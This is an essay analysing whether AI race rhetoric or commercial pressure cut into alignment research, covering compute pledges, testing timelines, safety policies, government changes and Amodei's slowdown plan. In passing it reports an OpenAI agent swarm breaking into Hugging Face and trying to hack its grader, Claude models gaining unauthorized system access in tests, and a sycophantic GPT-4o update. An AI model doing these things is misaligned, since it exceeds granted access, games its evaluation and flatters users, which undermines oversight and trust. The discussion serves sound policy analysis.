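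A company can use more compute for safety without slowing its progress in capability if it takes that compute from customers. In one of Gan's scenarios, customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the takeoff, and the company uses the freed compute for safety. It uses most of this compute early, when safety work does the most good because the knowledge it produces protects every later model. Each new level of capability arrives on the same date as it would have otherwise, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

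The model has only one company, though, and represents its rivals with a deadline. In a real market, customers who wait too long for answers can move to a competitor. Commercial competition can therefore draw money and effort away from alignment even where nobody fears losing the race to build a more powerful model.

Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026). If 5% of that went to safety research instead, it would provide about $28 billion. That is about 16 times what the 11 grantmakers expect to give in 2026, though Anthropic would spread the money over several years. A small change in one company's priorities could therefore matter more for safety research than a large change in donations.

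#### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it pledged to give Superalignment 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. According to Longterm Wiki, the company never fully delivered it. When Leike resigned, he wrote that his team had struggled for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", by which he meant OpenAI's own products rather than competition with China.

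Even a company that kept this promise would have given alignment a shrinking share of its compute as it grew, because the promise covered a fixed amount. If compute doubles every six months, 20% of the original stock is 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers asked for at least a third of companies' AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, an amount that would grow with those budgets.

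A different 20% figure dates from August 2026, when OpenAI expanded its monitoring of advanced models. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring takes compute equal to "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. (Inference is running a model, as opposed to training it.) That is much less than a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, and monitoring is a safeguard rather than alignment research. But OpenAI accepted this extra demand on its compute while competing with Anthropic and Google.

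OpenAI's figures for the same month also show where compute went when the company restricted a model. After early tests suggested that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI moved it to more secure systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other classes rose by 17.2%. Some of the chips may have gone to safety work on the other models, but restricting one model does not by itself give alignment researchers more compute.

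### Time before release

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Google, Meta and xAI as rivals. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

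The Wall Street Journal gave a similar account of GPT-4o's launch. It reported that OpenAI's executives wanted to announce the model before Google's developer conference in May 2024, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, one day before Google's event.

A shorter testing period does not always mean less testing, since software can now run tests in an afternoon that took people weeks. But some problems take time to find. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that certain dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. Suppose that testers are equally likely to find such a capability in any week and need two months on average. They would find it within six months 95% of the time, but within one week only 11%. To do as well in a week as in six months, they would have to work 26 times as fast.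 Automation might make that possible for known dangers that a program can check for, but is less likely to for dangers nobody has thought of.

By 2026, the time developers waited before releasing a model had become a less complete measure of caution because some accidents happened before release. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. Its developers had not been monitoring it because they had underestimated what it could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A longer wait between training and launch would not have prevented this. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards (*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*).

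### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Companies' safety policies are better evidence about competition than anonymous complaints, because the companies wrote the policies themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the change to its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

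The clause applies to a rival in any country and does not mention China. The reasoning is that OpenAI's caution achieves little once someone else has released an equally dangerous model. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a biological weapon can go to the less careful company.

The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment. If two companies' models each have an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The second model therefore adds nine percentage points of risk, almost as much as the first. The 2025 framework covers AI that can improve itself as well as biological, chemical and cyber threats, so the clause also applies to a danger that a second careless company would make considerably worse.

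Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions committed it to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place, though a footnote already allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without them. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

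Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense if competitors were speeding ahead. In its announcement, Anthropic also cited a policy shift toward competitiveness and economic growth, and little progress on safety in Washington. This is the closest any of these companies comes to blaming the political mood for a weaker promise. That is not the same as blaming speeches about China, since Washington had other reasons to favor growth.

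Anthropic used similar reasoning in its October share filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI takes over much of its AI research. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, which a company selling shares has an obvious reason to do.

Companies have also tightened their rules during the race. OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026 and paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The break-in apparently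 outweighed the pressure to keep going, at least for a while.

### How governments changed their priorities

#### The American and British institutes

Race rhetoric had a more direct role in government. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on their risks. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes how President Trump replaced Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025 with one about American leadership and removing barriers to AI development. In March 2025, Wired reported that new instructions to researchers working with the institute dropped "AI safety" from the skills expected of them and added economic competitiveness as an aim.

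In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said of earlier rules that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI still tests models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, but its new tasks include looking for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies.

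Britain dropped the word "safety" even earlier, in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. But the institute kept its budget of about £66 million a year and continued its work on loss of control. That July, it and several partners started the Alignment Project, which offered £15 million to outside researchers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the contributors. The American institute, by comparison, had started with no more than $10 million from Congress. The two governments chose similar new names but treated alignment very differently, so a new name is weak evidence that a government has lost interest in alignment.

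#### Hegseth's order

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the American military to adopt AI faster. He wrote that military AI would be a race "and therefore speed wins", and that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

Arbel and Tokson add "between humans and AI" in brackets after "alignment". People who work on AI safety would naturally read the term that way, but Hegseth did not define it. Much of his order is about removing bureaucratic obstacles, so he may have meant agreement among the department's offices. Either way, he cited a race as a reason to accept more risk, and he had the authority to act on that argument.

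Hegseth's order is therefore the clearest case of race rhetoric working against caution. Its direct effect on alignment research is harder to see, because the Pentagon mostly buys frontier models rather than building them. But the Pentagon can still put pressure on the companies that build them. The order called for contracts that allow any lawful use of AI. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Those limits are a safety practice rather than alignment work, but the dispute showed other developers that they could lose government business by being cautious.

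#### The White House Accord

The same administration later asked companies for more safety work. On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on four layers of safety controls and audits. In early December, Reuters reported the first deadlines. The companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

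The Accord, which DeepSeek did not sign, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from moving faster. It could still increase safety work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have safety teams, so the requirement should matter most for xAI, if the contractor's description of it is still accurate.

Trump signed the Accord less than three weeks after saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Race rhetoric evidently did not stop him from supporting safety teams and auditors, though it may help explain why he preferred voluntary promises to a law.

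### Alignment work that competition encourages

Some alignment work makes a product better, so competition gives companies a reason to pay for it. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train a model called InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, more than 100 times as many.

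Reliability matters even more now that companies sell agents that act for their customers. Arbel and Tokson point out that users care about reliability and cost as well as how smart a system is. They think the United States should try to lead in AI that is both highly capable and safe.

Customers do not always reward alignment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in tests with users, although some of OpenAI's expert testers thought something was wrong. The company withdrew it within days after public complaints. Competition for users had helped create the problem, and OpenAI probably fixed it partly because it feared losing them. Customers could see the flattery, but they could not see if a model behaved well in tests and badly elsewhere, so a company gains little commercially from research on that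 danger until something goes wrong.

Rivalry with China can also support alignment. The White House plan "Winning the Race" proposed a Pentagon research program on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust. It argued that the military could not safely rely on unpredictable systems. The plan did not specify how much funding the program would receive. Its reasoning is the opposite of Hegseth's, since it treats poor alignment as an obstacle to military use.

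Security spending is a similar case. American developers protect their models' weights partly because Chinese competitors might steal them, and a thief could remove the models' safeguards. Some of the same protections also keep the model itself contained. OpenAI put Astra in more secure systems because of what Astra might do rather than the risk of theft. But secrecy can keep outside alignment researchers away from the models they need to study.

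In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for deception, flattery and other alignment problems, and both published the results, even though they were competing for the same customers. A few months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that competition had shortened OpenAI's own tests.

### Rhetoric or commercial pressure

Inside the companies, commercial pressure explains alignment work's losses better than race rhetoric does. OpenAI hurried GPT-4o because of Google's conference, its products took compute from Superalignment, and Anthropic weakened its promise because of competitors in general. The accounts of these decisions hardly mention China, although a company could have used it as a patriotic excuse in each case. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, treats commercial and national competition as separate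 ways of looking at AI development.

Arbel and Tokson disagree in part. They accept that companies would still compete if nobody spoke of a national race, but expect that developers would then balance speed and safety better. In their view, talk of a race either puts real pressure on companies or gives those that neglect safety "a convenient alibi". If the pressure is real, less rhetoric would mean more safety work, but companies that had only used the rhetoric as an alibi would look for another excuse, and might change little unless customers or regulators stopped accepting excuses.

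Arms-race rhetoric deserves more of the blame in government. Hegseth's reasoning depends on a military race, and the American institute's new remit puts national competition ahead of general safety concerns. But the Trump administration would probably have changed the institute even without a Chinese rival, because it dislikes regulation.

The direct financial cost to alignment was probably small. All governments together spent at most $200 million on AI safety in 2025, by the wiki's estimate. Even if they would have spent twice as much without race rhetoric, alignment lost at most $200 million, which is less than the $600 million that Coefficient Giving alone expects to add in 2026.

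Race rhetoric could do much more harm indirectly, by helping to prevent rules that bind every company and so remove most of the disadvantage of testing for longer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for shared safety thresholds enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears*). If race rhetoric helped to prevent such rules, it contributed to shortened tests and weaker promises, even though the immediate pressure was commercial. How much it contributed depends on whether Congress would otherwise have passed the rules, and its record on technology laws gives little reason for confidence that it would have.

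## Whether a country or company can slow down while rivals continue

Some people who fear that advanced AI could escape human control still want the United States to stay ahead of China, because a long lead would give it time to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this in 2024. In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei turned a version of the argument into a plan, and his company, Anthropic, began to act on it.

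### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack their grader. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

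Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

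His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
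3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that Amodei would have democracies slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, Amodei also wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them.

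In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future models.

Anthropic had already taken some steps by itself. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment projects. Amodei said no safety or security incident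 had prompted the delay. OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, though a company gives up much less by endorsing guardrails than by delaying a model.

### What a six-week delay achieves

In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months.

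The effect on AI progress is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI development, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. The group compares when AI reaches a given level in the model with and without a policy. Because the inputs are very uncertain, it reports the median of a wide range of results.

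The delay slows progress so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so a training run that starts in January should benefit from at least six more weeks of ideas. The main loss is that the next model starts helping with research later. If that model would make research 6% faster, for example, six weeks without it would mean losing about two and a half days of progress (42 days × 0.06). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

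A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long one would delay superintelligence, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
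| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

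Even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In his figures for the 60-day wait, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous.

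These estimates of when AI becomes dangerous don't account for how well Anthropic prepares its next model. The company has six more weeks to improve that model's alignment and protect its weights. The transfer of staff may matter more than delaying either dangerous AI or the next model. One incomplete count found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and Anthropic moved more than a sixth of that number at once.

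### How much delay a lead can pay for

Amodei's condition implies a maximum delay. Suppose that American and Chinese developers normally advance at the same speed, and that the Americans lead by L months. If the Americans slow to a fraction f of their normal speed while the Chinese continue, China catches up after L/(1 − f) months. By then the Americans have given up

(1 − f) × L/(1 − f) = L

months of progress. However gently they slow down, the total delay they can afford equals their lead. With the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured, they could stop for seven months or work at half speed for 14. Either way, their next big advance would come seven months late.

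That is less than Amodei wants, but the calculation assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that it does. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal. If China slowed by a share k of the American slowdown, the longest delay America could take without falling behind would rise from L, the length of its lead, to L/(1 − k). A seven-month lead would then allow a one-year delay if k were about 42%, and a two-year delay if k were about 71%.

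Nobody has measured k, but Kyle Chan's view that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress suggests that it is well below 100%. Still, the more China copies American AI, the more America can slow down without losing its lead. This weakens the common argument that America must hurry because China merely copies its AI. Theft of a finished model is different because copying the best weights wipes out the lead at once. Anthropic's decision to use part of its delay to work on security therefore helps protect the lead as well as the public.

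A single company can slow down for much less time than a country before its rivals catch up. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI or Google is probably a few months at most, and the company has said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating a wider debate (quoted secondhand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This is why Amodei's plan needs companies to coordinate. Lifland estimates that the training delay used up about 1% of a seven-month national lead over China. That lead left room for a much longer delay, so competition at home was the tighter limit.

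#### Knowing the size of the lead

The condition is hard to apply even within Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. If the United States slowed down by 12 months when its true lead was 6, China would be 6 months ahead. If it slowed down by 6 months when its true lead was 12, it would give up half the time it could have used for safety. Evaluators inside American companies could reduce the uncertainty about unreleased American models, but not about unreleased Chinese ones.

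#### Spending the lead on safety

A company also has to gain a lead before it can use it to slow down. Amodei admits in Part 2 that being ahead "also accelerates the field", because competitors respond. If Anthropic's effort to get ahead made everyone reach dangerous capabilities six months sooner, Anthropic would have to delay everyone's progress by six months just to undo that effect. Amodei thinks the leader can make up for this by pulling others toward better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice.

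Nothing forces a leader to use its time this way. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Outside evaluators with real access would partly address his objection, and Anthropic says it has begun working with some. But an evaluator who finds that a company has wasted a delay cannot make it wait longer unless a law or contract gives someone that power.

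Lifland disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much time alignment needs. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. He thus accepts the China condition too, but as a last resort. By contrast, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI wins.

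### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Amodei warns that Chinese projects would either run alignment risks that American companies avoid or, if they escaped those risks, be able to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

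Bauschard mainly objects that Amodei does not say what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories. A better model alone does not produce drones, because an army also needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. Bauschard would worry about a specific gap, such as a Chinese system that could attack American weapons through their software when no American system could detect the attack or repair the damage.

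He also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself. Amodei fears that AI will escape human control, yet when he discusses China, he treats AI as a weapon that its users can control. A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

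Amodei has a good answer to the charge of contradiction, since his warning applies whether or not China keeps control of its AI. A runaway Chinese system would threaten Americans regardless of how many factories China had. Specific gaps of the kind Bauschard asks for also exist. British and American testers found one in hacking between Kimi K3 and the best models. That gap favored the United States, but it shows that one side can be far ahead in a militarily important skill while general rankings look close. A government can reasonably guard against a Chinese lead of this kind without proof that it will happen.

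Amodei's reply is weaker when it compares how careful American and Chinese developers are. He writes that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks, but the same essay uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for a slowdown. Days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. A Chinese lead would add to the danger of losing control of AI only if Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, or if the change in who was ahead made both sides rush.

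### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

If American companies cannot gain a year or two by themselves, they need an agreement with China. Earlier in 2026, the two governments were considering official talks on AI led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Transformer noted. Bessent was an unlikely advocate of shared rules because he had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

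When Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Amodei applauded both steps. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University explains that such a channel would be useful because when two governments distrust each other, each may mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. AI systems also act so quickly that officials have little time to find out which it is. China might have made this mistake if the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese hospital instead.

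Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) compares what each side said afterward. China's official account had one line on AI, saying that the countries should strengthen communication, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Bessent added that the leaders did not want AI to be autonomous in major military actions, which China's account did not mention. Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation.

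#### What an agreement would have to settle

None of these statements limits the speed of AI development, and such a limit would be hard to check. Satellites can spot new data centers and power plants, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic treats all its compute as a single pool, so its buildings would look the same from above during a pause in pretraining. A 14-day wait would be harder to check, because an inspector would have to know which model a company's researchers were using on a given day. Amodei's embedded evaluators could find out, but China and America would both have to admit them to their companies while each fears that the other will steal its models. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) reviews methods that one country can use alone and others that need both.

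The two countries would also want different terms. America would keep its lead if both slowed to half speed, but China could catch up if both agreed to stop at the same level of capability. Peter Salib expects Beijing to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) he wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade unless China accepts a mutual slowdown. Amodei's approach has a similar difficulty because he asks China to cooperate on safety while trying to keep it behind.

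### How China answered

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The state newspaper Global Times quoted three researchers who said that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. One of them, Liu Shaoshan, said that once people describe AI as decisive for national security, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". By this reasoning, Beijing has little reason to treat the essay as one executive's private opinion.

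Global Times also adopted the American critics' main argument. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who said that containing China was taking up more of Washington's attention and that safety was in danger of "being pushed aside". China's foreign ministry blamed fear-mongering and "vicious competition" for obstructing global rules on AI. The argument suits a government that wants fewer export controls and slower American AI development, so its appearance in state media adds no evidence that it is true. But self-interest does not make it false, and Chen could cite a real example. The day before, House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety and warned that losing the American edge would be a national security threat.

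The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports Chan's view that China has become reluctant to discuss either safety or export controls because Americans have tied the two together. If he is right, the harm comes less from the word "race" than from pairing requests for cooperation with demands for tighter controls.

The best testimony about the rhetoric itself is still a remark that Samm Sacks reported from Shanghai, that the first line of the White House plan had made things very hard for Chinese advocates of guardrails. But the remark came from one person at one meeting, and Sacks already doubted that rivalry was the right way to describe the US-China relationship. Chinese safety policy has advanced since then. In September 2026 the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which explicitly covers loss of control,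 and officials later announced plans for a law on the whole life cycle of AI systems. The American plan may have weakened the advocates of guardrails for a time, but it did not defeat them.

### Competing on safety

Thorbecke argues that safety has become a field of competition in its own right. Until recently, Chinese companies rarely took part. She cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, in which only 3.6%, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Several leading companies then changed their practice within weeks:

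- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.

Thorbecke thinks this weakens the American argument that nobody can slow down because of China. It is also relevant to Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would run risks that American ones avoid, and it somewhat resembles his "race to the top". The causes are uncertain, though. She mentions the debate abroad and growing pressure from Chinese officials, and a government obsessed with control has its own reasons to fear uncontrolled AI. Chinese companies may also want to attract foreign customers who ask for safety reports.

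Competition on safety rewards what outsiders can see, and a company can publish a long report without making its model much safer. Moonshot's step is more substantial, because users who download a model can often remove its guardrails but cannot easily add an ability it lacks. None of the Chinese measures that Thorbecke lists slows development of the next model, so companies can compete on safety and speed at the same time.

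### Whether the talks count against the critics

Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" on September 13, and before the month was over his government had agreed to a hotline with China. The talks in Shenzhen followed two months later. This is strong evidence against critics' claim that race rhetoric prevents cooperation.

A hotline is weaker evidence against the claim that the rhetoric limits what the two governments can agree on. Rivals need hotlines because they are rivals. Xiao points out that Washington and Moscow set up hotlines and signed arms control agreements at the height of the Cold War. A hotline slows neither side down, whereas a limit on development would, and after two summits the governments had not announced such a limit. A president who has promised to win would find one hard to defend at home. But even if no politician had spoken of a race, American negotiators would worry about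 secret Chinese training runs, and Chinese negotiators would refuse to stay in second place.

Xiao suggests that the two countries start with exchanges on how to test AI for dangers, joint exercises on system failures and a shared vocabulary for risks. Neither side would have to slow down or accept inspectors, so distrust over verification could not easily explain a failure to agree. If the governments rejected even these proposals because cooperation would look like weakness, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.
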